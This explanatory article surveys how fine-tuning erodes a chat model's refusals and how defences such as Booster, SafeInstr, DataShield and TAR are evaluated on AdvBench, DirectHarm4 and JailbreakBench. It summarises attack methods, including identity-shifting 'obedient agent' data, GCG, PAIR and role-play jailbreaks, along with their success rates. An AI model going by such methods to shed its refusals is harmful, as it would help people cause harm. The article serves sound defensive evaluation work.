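# Evaluating defences that keep a language model's refusals through fine-tuning: AdvBench, DirectHarm4, JailbreakBench and the cost in utility

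## What fine-tuning does to refusal, and what a defence is supposed to keep

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task or to give it a particular style. Companies and researchers do it often because it costs far less than training a model from scratch. But a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests often answers more of them after fine-tuning, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to preserve refusals through fine-tuning. To evaluate a defence, they usually measure how often the model answers harmful requests from published lists such as AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench, and how well it does on ordinary tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

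### Safety training, refusal and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, and some of the knowledge it picks up is harmful. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, using instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns to produce answers that people prefer. The part of this training that deals with harmful requests is called safety training. Its examples typically pair a harmful request with a refusal, an answer that declines to help. The resulting safety-trained chat model is the starting model for any later fine-tuning.

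Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each example *i* consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user message $u_i$ and the wanted answer $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the starting weights, training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta),$$

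which means making the wanted answers as probable as possible. No term in this sum concerns requests outside the fine-tuning data, so refusal survives only if the change happens to leave it alone. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose products it adds to them.

Fine-tuning data may contain harmful requests with compliant answers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses *p* for the harmful share of the data and treats benign fine-tuning as the special case *p* = 0. If *p* is above zero, the fine-tuning is harmful, whether or not the person who supplied the data meant it to be.

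### The finding of 2023

Most of the evidence consists of attack success rates (ASRs), the share of harmful prompts for which a judge counts the model's answer as harmful or compliant. The judge can be a rule, a classifier or a language model.

The standard demonstration of the problem comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI fine-tuned for customers on its own servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The percentages below count only answers that scored 5, so they are a strict form of attack success rate (ASR).

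| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, and for Llama 2 it took five training steps. The "obedient agent" examples contain no harmful text, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. They train the model to take on a new, absolutely obedient identity and to open its answers with a promise to comply. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, with roughly 50,000 and 15,000 examples. Fine-tuning on them weakens refusals much less, but it does so even when the user has no wish to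 weaken them.

Some of these figures depend heavily on how Qi and colleagues ran the experiment. They removed examples that looked safety-related from both benign collections (1,902 from Alpaca), so a customer who uploads the original Alpaca might see a smaller effect. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, Llama 2's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 46.4% instead of 16.1%; with LoRA it was 25.2%. Even the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning range from 0% to 5.5%, because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

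Both models are old, but later ones show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

### Recognition stays, compliance rises

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not make a model forget which requests are harmful. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the internal numbers it computes while it reads a prompt or writes an answer. The difference between its average activations on harmless and on harmful prompts gave a direction for perceived harmfulness, and the difference between its activations on compliant and on refusing answers gave a direction for compliance. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model handles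 perceived harmfulness and compliance separately.

They then ran the DirectHarm4 prompts through the model before and after benign fine-tuning. The prompts' representations hardly moved along the harmfulness direction but moved a good deal along the compliance direction, from the middle layers onward. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters after fine-tuning. The clusters show only that the information distinguishing these prompts is still in the network, and the model might use it less than before.

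Guo and colleagues reach a similar view by other means. In their fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grows through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grows earlier and ends higher. When they copied the final-layer activation of the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, refusal regained 96.9% of its lead at the first position of the answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the output at that position depends almost entirely on the final-layer activation. The ease of restoring refusal is stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples returned the ASR to 0%. In a variant with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports that refusal is suppressed while detection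 is preserved, in models that take sound as input.

If this account is right, a defence has to keep the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it, but doesn't need to teach the model anything new about harm.

The two groups differ on how much the choice of benign data matters. DataShield, a defence, scores each training example by how far it would push the model along the compliance direction, and drops the highest-scoring ones. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 1.5% on DirectHarm4, against 36.75% for 1,000 random examples. Guo and colleagues instead picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety, and the ASR still ended above 52%. Both results can be true, because the studies used different selection rules and different training (LoRA for DataShield, full fine-tuning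 for Guo and colleagues). But they leave open how well a filter can protect refusals under more aggressive fine-tuning than LoRA.

### Before, during or after

Researchers usually sort defences by when they act. Huang and colleagues describe examples of each kind and add a class of defences that remove harmful text from the data before the model's first training.

Booster acts before fine-tuning, while the developer is still doing the safety training. It minimises

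$$f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right),$$

where *f* is the model's error on refusals and *h* its error on harmful answers. The bracket measures how much better one simulated step of harmful training would make the model at harmful answers. By keeping that quantity small, Booster produces a model that learns little from such a step.

SafeInstr acts during fine-tuning. It mixes examples of refusal into the user's data, so the training objective includes terms about harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried the same idea on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples gave a harmful rate of 91.8%, and adding 100 safety examples lowered it to 23.0%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also acts during fine-tuning, trying to protect the internal features behind refusal.

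Antidote acts afterwards. It scores the weights of the fine-tuned model by their importance for harmful output and sets the highest-scoring ones to zero.

The boundaries between the classes are unclear. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, places Self-Degraded Defense at the fine-tuning stage, while Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, count it among the defences applied before fine-tuning. For an evaluator, the label matters less than who has to carry out the method.

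### Who controls the fine-tuning

In the first of two situations, a provider runs the fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload data and can use the resulting model, but cannot access its weights. The provider chooses the algorithm and its settings, can inspect and filter the uploads, and can repair the model before anyone uses it. It can therefore use all three kinds of defence. Some papers deliberately restrict the provider. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), it controls only the safety training and never sees the customer's data, so the defence has to work when the harmful share of that data is unknown.

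In the second situation the weights are public, so anyone can download them and fine-tune with any data and any settings. A well-meaning developer can still mix in refusals or repair the model afterwards, but nobody can make an attacker do so. Hossain and colleagues point out that the only defences that remain are those the original developer built in before release.

Their results for that case are discouraging. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine attacks. For each attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR, a defence that trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also reduced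 the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

The defences worked better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Once the team had tuned Booster's settings, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the same family of defences left it at 0.82 or more. A defence may therefore be useful to a provider who limits what customers can do, but almost useless for publicly released weights. Anyone claiming that a defence works should specify which of these situations they mean.

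### Three models, two measurements each

According to Huang and colleagues, a defence should keep harmfulness low after fine-tuning and let the model do about as well on the user's task as it would have without the defence. To check this, an evaluator needs at least three models: the starting model, the same model after plain fine-tuning (the identical run with no defence), and the model after fine-tuning with the defence. The evaluator needs to measure each model's safety, normally as an ASR, and its utility, on the task itself and preferably on some general ability too.

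Zhang and colleagues report all three ASRs side by side. These are their results on DirectHarm4, with 10,000 Alpaca examples as the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Starting | Plain fine-tuning | With DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

Judging a defence requires both the ASR before fine-tuning (the first column) and the ASR after plain fine-tuning (the middle column). In the top row, the defence cuts the ASR almost in half compared with plain fine-tuning, but the defended model still answers three times as many harmful prompts as the model the developer released. Without the middle column, the second row would look like the best defence of the three, because the ASR ends within two points of where it began. But plain fine-tuning had raised that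 model's ASR by only 11 points, so there was little to defend against. The filter removed 9.5 points of ASR there and 35 from Qwen2.5, even though the final figure for Qwen2.5 looks worse.

The third model has to match the second in everything except the defence, which is difficult. DataShield drops a fifth of the training examples, so its models trained on 8,000 and the undefended ones on 10,000. A further run with 2,000 examples dropped at random would show how much of the gain comes from the smaller dataset.

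Measuring utility also requires the starting model, the plainly fine-tuned model and the defended model after fine-tuning. A defence that stopped the weights from changing would keep every refusal but teach the model nothing. An evaluator can detect this only by comparison with the starting model's task score, and can judge how much there was to learn only from the plainly fine-tuned model's score. Plain fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues with 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. An evaluator who compared the defended model only with the starting model would blame the defence for that loss. For defences built in before release, TAR's low score suggests testing a fourth model, the hardened one before any fine-tuning.

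Papers use "base", the name of the first column, for different models. Zhang and colleagues use it for the safety-trained chat model. Hossain and colleagues use it for a model that has had no training as an assistant, and so has hardly any refusals to lose. Huang and colleagues use "base model" for both, and note that one line of work begins with a model without assistant training and does the safety training itself. In those papers, the starting model is the model after that safety training, and its ASR is the figure to look for.

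## Choosing the harmful prompts

Evaluators usually take their harmful prompts from published lists, which saves work and lets readers compare results across papers. The three most common lists, AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench, all contain direct requests, which are harmful requests made without any trick to get round refusal. But a fine-tuned model can seem to have kept its refusals when tested on one list and to have lost many of them when tested on another, so the choice of prompts needs as much thought as the choice of defence.

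### AdvBench

Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 alongside a method for attacking chat models. Evaluators use its "harmful behaviors" part, a set of 520 short instructions on subjects such as misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. According to Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, people wrote some of the instructions and an uncensored version of the Vicuna model generated others from examples. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of 13 prompt sets, Young and Moody (2026) describe AdvBench as curated by hand. The account by Lyu and colleagues is more specific, and machine generation would help explain why the set is so repetitive.

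AdvBench has no formal categories. Its creators alone decided what counted as harmful, and they reported no measure of agreement between raters. Young and Moody count 129 requests for working code among its 520 prompts. In an unpublished benchmark, also by Young and Moody, 13 models specialised in programming refused requests for harmful text more often than matching requests for harmful code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A single AdvBench refusal rate averages over both kinds of request, so a model could lose most of its refusals on code while the overall rate changed only a little.

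AdvBench's more serious defect is repetition. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after removing duplicates by hand and by machine. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between every pair of prompts. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set, and at 0.99, more than 11% were almost exact copies. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no close match, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had also noticed that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

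Repeating behaviours across prompts makes a result look more precise than it is. At an ASR of 10%, 520 independent prompts would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If a model treats every version of a behaviour alike, the set has at most 58 independent items, and the standard error is at least 3.9 points. The true standard error is probably between these two cases, since small changes of wording sometimes change an answer. Repetition also gives extra weight to the behaviours the creators happened to repeat, which an evaluator can avoid by keeping one prompt per behaviour.

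### DirectHarm4

Lyu and colleagues built DirectHarm4 because some of their fine-tuned models seemed safe on AdvBench but still answered many harmful requests of certain types. They went through about ten categories and kept four in which models complied more readily: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Each category has 100 requests, written as imperatives like those in AdvBench.

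For malware and phishing, GPT-4 generated 100 requests per category from a description of the category, and the team reviewed and edited them. The same method gave poor results for drugs and disinformation, where some requests were barely harmful and others were too vague to answer. For these categories, the team wrote a few good examples, had GPT-4 produce more, and used the best of those as examples for another round. They then picked 100 of roughly 300 by hand, removing duplicates and weak items.

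The requests in DirectHarm4 contain no jailbreaking tricks, because Lyu and colleagues wanted prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse easily. They regard safe answers to these requests as a minimal requirement for a fine-tuned model. This makes the dataset well suited to testing whether a defence preserves refusals.

DirectHarm4 leaves out the categories where refusals held up better, so an ASR of 30% on it does not estimate how often the model would comply with harmful requests in general. Its categories also reflect weaknesses found in models from 2023 and 2024, mainly Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A newer model might lose its refusals first in a category that DirectHarm4 lacks.

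### JailbreakBench contains two different tests

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The categories include malware, physical harm, privacy, tailored expert advice and government decision-making. Eighteen of the behaviours came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge (a 2023 competition whose prompts HarmBench later absorbed), and 55 were new. Chao and colleagues checked that each behaviour was unique and that a model could carry it out in text, which they say is not true of many earlier sets. They also wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which are useful for measuring over-refusal.

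JBB-Behaviors, the set of harmful requests in JailbreakBench, gives broad coverage at low cost. But it has only 100 requests, ten per category, so a single answer changes the overall attack success rate (ASR) by one percentage point and a category's rate by ten.

JailbreakBench also has a separate set of jailbreak prompts, which wrap the same behaviours in text designed to defeat refusal. Some come from GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes refusal less likely, and some from PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompt. Others use a popular handwritten role-play template or a prompt template refined by random search. On an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR and the role-play template each succeeded on 0% of behaviours, GCG on 3% and the random-search prompts on 90%.

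"Tested on JailbreakBench" can describe a plain request that nearly every chat model refuses or an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against a model whose safety training is intact. Papers do not always make clear which they mean. *RefusalGuard* describes JailbreakBench as a test of "more adversarially phrased prompts", which suggests the stored jailbreaks, but it does not specify which prompts the model received. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) calls the whole benchmark a curated collection of jailbreak prompts. Without knowing which prompts were used, a reader cannot compare a JailbreakBench figure with other results.

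Stored jailbreaks are also hard to interpret in a fine-tuning study, because attackers optimised many of them against particular weights and fine-tuning changes those weights. If a stored jailbreak stops working afterwards, the model may have become safer, or the attack may no longer suit the new weights. Plain requests avoid this ambiguity. Stored jailbreaks can still be informative if the evaluator reports them separately. For example, when Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, the success rate of GCG attacks from JailbreakBench rose from 4% to 36.7%.

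### The same model on AdvBench and DirectHarm4

That fine-tuned Llama 2 is also the clearest example of how much the prompt set matters. Fine-tuning barely changed its ASR on AdvBench, from 0.19% to 0.26%, but raised it from 2.75% to 11.00% on DirectHarm4.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, fine-tuning data and prompt templates (the fixed text that surrounds each user message). In every row below, they used the same template for fine-tuning and testing. GPT-4 scored the responses and, as in the study by Qi and colleagues, only the top score counted as a successful attack.

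| Model and fine-tuning data | Safety prompt in template | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | no | 0.19% → 0.26% | 2.75% → 11.00% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | yes | 0.00% → 0.32% | 0.00% → 18.08% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | no | 0.19% → 2.12% | 2.75% → 36.25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | no | 0.00% → 1.15% | 4.50% → 3.05% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | yes | 0.00% → 0.19% | 0.75% → 27.00% |
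| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | no | 20.19% → 60.77% | 50.00% → 77.25% |

OpenOrca contains general questions with worked answers, and ChatDoctor contains conversations between patients and doctors. The "safety prompt" is a standing instruction to be helpful but avoid harmful content.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo row is the most extreme. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model gave fully harmful answers to 1 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 108 of 400 DirectHarm4 prompts. An evaluator using only AdvBench would have concluded that the fine-tuning was safe and that no defence was needed. Both sets use direct commands and were scored by the same judge, so neither the style of the requests nor the judge can explain the gap. The remaining explanations are the subject matter and the fact that Lyu and colleagues picked the DirectHarm4 categories for being troublesome.

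In the ChatDoctor row, the rate rose on AdvBench and fell on DirectHarm4, but this is much weaker evidence. Each change amounts to about six prompts, and repeated sampling of answers from the same model moved the rates by half a point or more. The sensible reading is that neither set showed much damage.

### Disagreement between other benchmarks

A more recent study found a disagreement about direction that is harder to dismiss. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, work at the National Research Council of Canada, tested fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources:

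- 440 from SORRY-Bench, spread over 44 narrow categories of risk
- 700 from the evaluation part of BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels, in 14 categories
- 500 from the BeaverTails test data that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent (the team calls this set BeaverTails-Intent)
- 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set designed mainly to detect over-refusal

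One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with LoRA, using four combinations of settings, and judged the answers to all four sets of harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3. After training, the average share of harmful answers was well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Whether fine-tuning appeared to make the model safer or less safe therefore depended on which of these two reasonable prompt sets the evaluator chose.

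On all four sets, harmfulness peaked early in training and then fell. The sets differed in how the trained model compared with the starting model, and a claim to have preserved refusals depends on that comparison. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the starting model was already fairly willing to answer in many of SORRY-Bench's categories, which would leave room for improvement, but they do not test this. The BeaverTails-Intent set is also a little uncertain, since the team agreed with GPT-4o's classification on only 78 of the 100 prompts they checked.

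Pooling the prompts would have hidden these differences and made the loss of safety look small and uniform. Over all 1,840 prompts, the starting model gave harmful answers 5.11% of the time, and the fine-tuned version with the highest mathematics score did so 6.93% of the time.

In their tests of deliberate tampering, Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method, as their main benchmark. Across their experiments, the increase in a model's StrongREJECT score correlated with the increase on three other benchmarks, at 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for SafetyGap and 0.54 for Policy-Eval. They take these correlations as support for reporting StrongREJECT alone.

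That may be good enough for their purpose, because most of the attacks did severe damage that any of the benchmarks would have detected. The correlations are less reassuring for someone judging a defence. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of the variation two benchmarks share, which is about half for JailbreakBench and less than a third for Policy-Eval. Agreement is probably worse in benign fine-tuning, where the changes are smaller.

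### When a set is too easy

Chat models have become very good at refusing the older prompts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, studied defences that rewrite a user's message or check the model's answer without changing the weights. They began with AdvBench and JailbreakBench but dropped both because the undefended models scored only 0.7% and 2.2%, too low for any defence to show a meaningful improvement. They switched to 300 prompts from HarmBench, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.0% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21.7%.

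The same pattern appears in newer and larger models. Golchin and Wetter tested ten such models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found an average ASR of 3.86% on AdvBench, 3.54% on StrongREJECT and 10.55% on HarmBench. They attribute the low figures largely to "triggering cues", blunt phrases such as "without getting caught" that safety-trained models have learned to refuse. They argue that hardly any real wrongdoer would type such phrases. If they are right, a low score on these sets is weak evidence of how a model would treat a more carefully worded request.

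Dropping every saturated set from a fine-tuning study would be a mistake, though. Bayoumi and colleagues wanted to make an intact model safer, so they needed prompts on which an intact model fails. A defence against fine-tuning is meant to stop the ASR from rising, so the set needs to show a rise after plain fine-tuning, and a set that every intact model passes can still show a large one. In *RefusalGuard*, LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ASR of 70.5% on AdvBench, 69.0% on DirectHarm4 and 75.0% on JailbreakBench. AdvBench was as good as the other two at revealing damage on that scale. In the Mistral row of the table above, the ASR on AdvBench also rises by 40 points.

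Small changes are easier to detect when the starting rate is low. If fine-tuning raises the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 1% to 4%, the number of harmful answers goes from 4 to 16, and the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent. On 300 HarmBench prompts, the same three-point rise from 34% to 37% means going from 102 harmful answers to 111, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. With a high starting rate, the ASR after fine-tuning also mixes prompts that the model already answered with prompts that it has stopped refusing.

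AdvBench's prompts are so easy to refuse that a model can lose a good deal of safety elsewhere before it begins to fail on them, as happened with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on GSM8K. AdvBench can therefore reveal a collapse in safety, but it often misses the mild damage that benign fine-tuning usually causes in models of this kind. A defended model's near-zero score on AdvBench is evidence for the defence only if fine-tuning without the defence pushed the score well above zero.

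### When the defence has seen similar prompts

Many defences, including SafeInstr and Booster, use their own harmful prompts. If those prompts resemble the ones in the test, the defence may teach the model to refuse only one kind of sentence, and the test results will wrongly suggest that the model's safety was preserved.

Lyu and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers, taken from an existing dataset, to GSM8K. Most of those requests are single commands asking for help with something harmful, so they closely resemble AdvBench and DirectHarm4 in style. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mixture, the ASR on AdvBench was 0% with every template, and the ASR on DirectHarm4 was at or near its level before fine-tuning.

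GSM-Danger provides a contrasting test, with 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. GPT-4 wrote them, using real GSM8K questions as examples. The harmful part is always the same AdvBench item, a request for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour such as drunk driving.

| Template | Test set | Starting model | GSM8K only | GSM8K and safety examples |
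|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DirectHarm4 | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| Minimal | GSM-Danger | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca style | DirectHarm4 | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
| Alpaca style | GSM-Danger | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| With safety prompt | DirectHarm4 | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% |
| With safety prompt | GSM-Danger | 0% | 38% | 12% |

(The DirectHarm4 figures for the safety prompt differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from a separate set of runs.)

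With the minimal template, the safety examples brought the ASR on DirectHarm4 below its level before fine-tuning. On GSM-Danger, they removed only 8 of the 18 points that fine-tuning had added. An evaluator who used only DirectHarm4 would have concluded that the problem was solved. With the other two templates, the safety examples removed roughly 70% to 75% of the rise on GSM-Danger, but the ASR still ended at 12% or 13%, well above its level before fine-tuning.

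It isn't clear why GSM-Danger was harder. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to its prompts looking unlike the safety examples. But the prompts also closely resemble the fine-tuning data, and after six passes through GSM8K a model may be strongly inclined to answer anything that looks like a word problem. Testing harmful prompts in an unfamiliar style unrelated to mathematics would have separated the two explanations. All 100 GSM-Danger prompts also contain the same harmful request, so they cannot show how the model handles other kinds of harm.

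A model fine-tuned on school mathematics will receive questions that look like school mathematics. Harmful requests in that form are therefore a fair practical test, whichever of the two explanations accounts for their difficulty.

The data used to build a defence can also overlap with the test prompts when the defence trains on no refusals. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses harmful AdvBench queries to estimate which of a model's parameters matter most for safety, and also includes AdvBench among its test sets. Splitting AdvBench randomly between the estimate and the test would not fully solve this, because about nine in ten of its prompts have a close match in the set and many near-copies would end up on both sides. The evaluator would need to group the prompts by behaviour first and keep each group on one side of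 the split.

Borrowing between benchmarks causes the same problem. Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench among the sets that derive from AdvBench or HarmBench. If a defence was developed using AdvBench, its development data therefore probably included some of JailbreakBench too, at least 18 behaviours. Searching the defence's data for near-copies of prompts from every test set will catch this overlap, but not the similarity of style that Lyu and colleagues found. To account for that, the evaluator also needs some prompts written in a different form.

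### What four other sets would add

HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments. Its categories come from the uses that leading model providers prohibit in their policies, so it suits a provider who wants to know whether customers' fine-tuned models still follow such rules. It also lets an evaluator compare a new result with the best-known results in the field.

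HarmBench's creators count 510 distinct behaviours, including some that involve images. The 200 standard text prompts resemble AdvBench's but are more varied. At the 0.85 threshold, Golchin and Wetter found close matches for 16% of HarmBench prompts, against roughly 89% for AdvBench. The contextual behaviours are more distinctive, because they give the model background material and ask for something specific to it. The creators argue that these tasks matter more because a search engine would not easily supply the answers. The high starting rates that Bayoumi and colleagues found are a drawback for a fine-tuning study, so HarmBench works better as a second test than as the main one.

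SORRY-Bench has the finest-grained categories. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes the full set as 450 prompts in 45 categories, plus 9,000 variants that alter the language of the originals. The even spread across categories is useful for finding damage outside the four that DirectHarm4 covers. The variants could show whether refusal survives a change of wording, but a sample would be enough, since 9,000 extra answers per model is a lot.

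StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories, according to *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025). As plain requests, they are about as easy as AdvBench's for the models that Golchin and Wetter tested. The main reasons to use StrongREJECT are its scoring method, which accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, and the chance to compare results with those of Hossain and colleagues.

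### A recommended combination

For a defence meant to survive benign fine-tuning, the following selection covers the main weaknesses at a reasonable cost.

| Prompts | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 400 | main figure: sensitive to mild damage, usually low at the start |
| SORRY-Bench, original prompts | 450 | finds damage in other categories |
| JBB-Behaviors, plain requests | 100 | broad, free of duplicates, with matching harmless requests |
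| Harmful requests in the form of the fine-tuning task | about 100 | tests beyond the style of the defence's own safety data |

The evaluator has to write the last group of prompts for each task, as Lyu and colleagues did for GSM8K. This group should use twenty or more different harmful requests instead of one. With medical fine-tuning data, for instance, the prompts would open like a patient's question.

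AdvBench is worth adding for comparison with earlier papers, or when the fine-tuning data is harmful and refusals are likely to collapse. One prompt for each distinct behaviour is enough. StrongREJECT makes sense for models with public weights, where the results of Hossain and colleagues are the natural comparison. Stored jailbreaks belong in a separate, named test that states the attack method.

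Before running the defence, the evaluator should test both the starting model and a model fine-tuned without the defence on every set. If fine-tuning without the defence does not raise the ASR on a set, that set can show only whether the defence does harm. If the ASR does not rise on any set, the fine-tuning was too mild to test the defence.

Evaluators can legitimately concentrate on categories where plain fine-tuning does damage, which is how DirectHarm4 came about. Choosing prompts after seeing the defended model's answers is not legitimate, because an evaluator could then keep only the prompts that the defended model refuses. Even selecting on the damage from plain fine-tuning exaggerates that damage somewhat if the same run is used to choose the prompts and measure the damage, since the model will have failed to refuse some prompts by chance. Measuring on a fresh run with a different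 random seed avoids this.

Each set should have its own line in the results. An average over all 1,050 prompts would depend mostly on SORRY-Bench and DirectHarm4, the largest sets, and could conceal the sort of disagreement that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. When results differ between sets, the evaluation can claim only that the defence preserved refusals for certain kinds of request and not for others.

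Judging the answers costs little compared with the fine-tuning itself. With one starting model, and three runs each of plain and defended fine-tuning, the four groups require 7,350 answers. Lyu and colleagues paid a little over $5 to have GPT-4 judge one model on AdvBench or DirectHarm4. At that 2024 price, judging all 7,350 answers would cost around $100.

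## Judging the answers and computing the attack success rate

An attack success rate is an average of verdicts. For $n$ harmful prompts $x_i$ and the model's answers $y_i$,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(x_i,y_i)\ge t\big],$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $t$ is the lowest score that counts as harmful, and the bracketed term is 1 if the score reaches $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Two papers can use the same prompts and still differ in how they generate the answers, in the judge and in the threshold.

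### Generating the answers

Decoding is how a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities it computes. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it samples. By default, JailbreakBench uses temperature 0 and stops each answer after 150 tokens, roughly 110 words. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used temperature 0.7 and a limit of 700 tokens.

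Temperature 0 makes runs repeatable, but it can hide a partial loss of safety, because a model that would comply with a request three times in ten will usually appear to refuse it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work by their own group in which changing the temperature substantially altered the measured safety of fine-tuned models. In Bin Safi's data, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the refusal rate on plain requests by 5 points for one model (only three requests out of 60) and 2 points for another (two out of 100). An evaluator can use temperature 0 for the main comparison and then draw several answers per prompt at the temperature users will get.

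A short token limit can also lower the ASR, because some answers stop before they reach the harmful detail. Chao and colleagues found that the ASR of some models differed by up to 3 points between running them locally and calling them through a hosting company. All the models being compared therefore need the same settings and software.

If a model reasons before it answers, the evaluator must also decide which parts of its output to give the judge. Bin Safi gave the judge only the visible answer, and counted an empty answer as a refusal if the model had refused in its hidden reasoning.

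### What each kind of judge looks for

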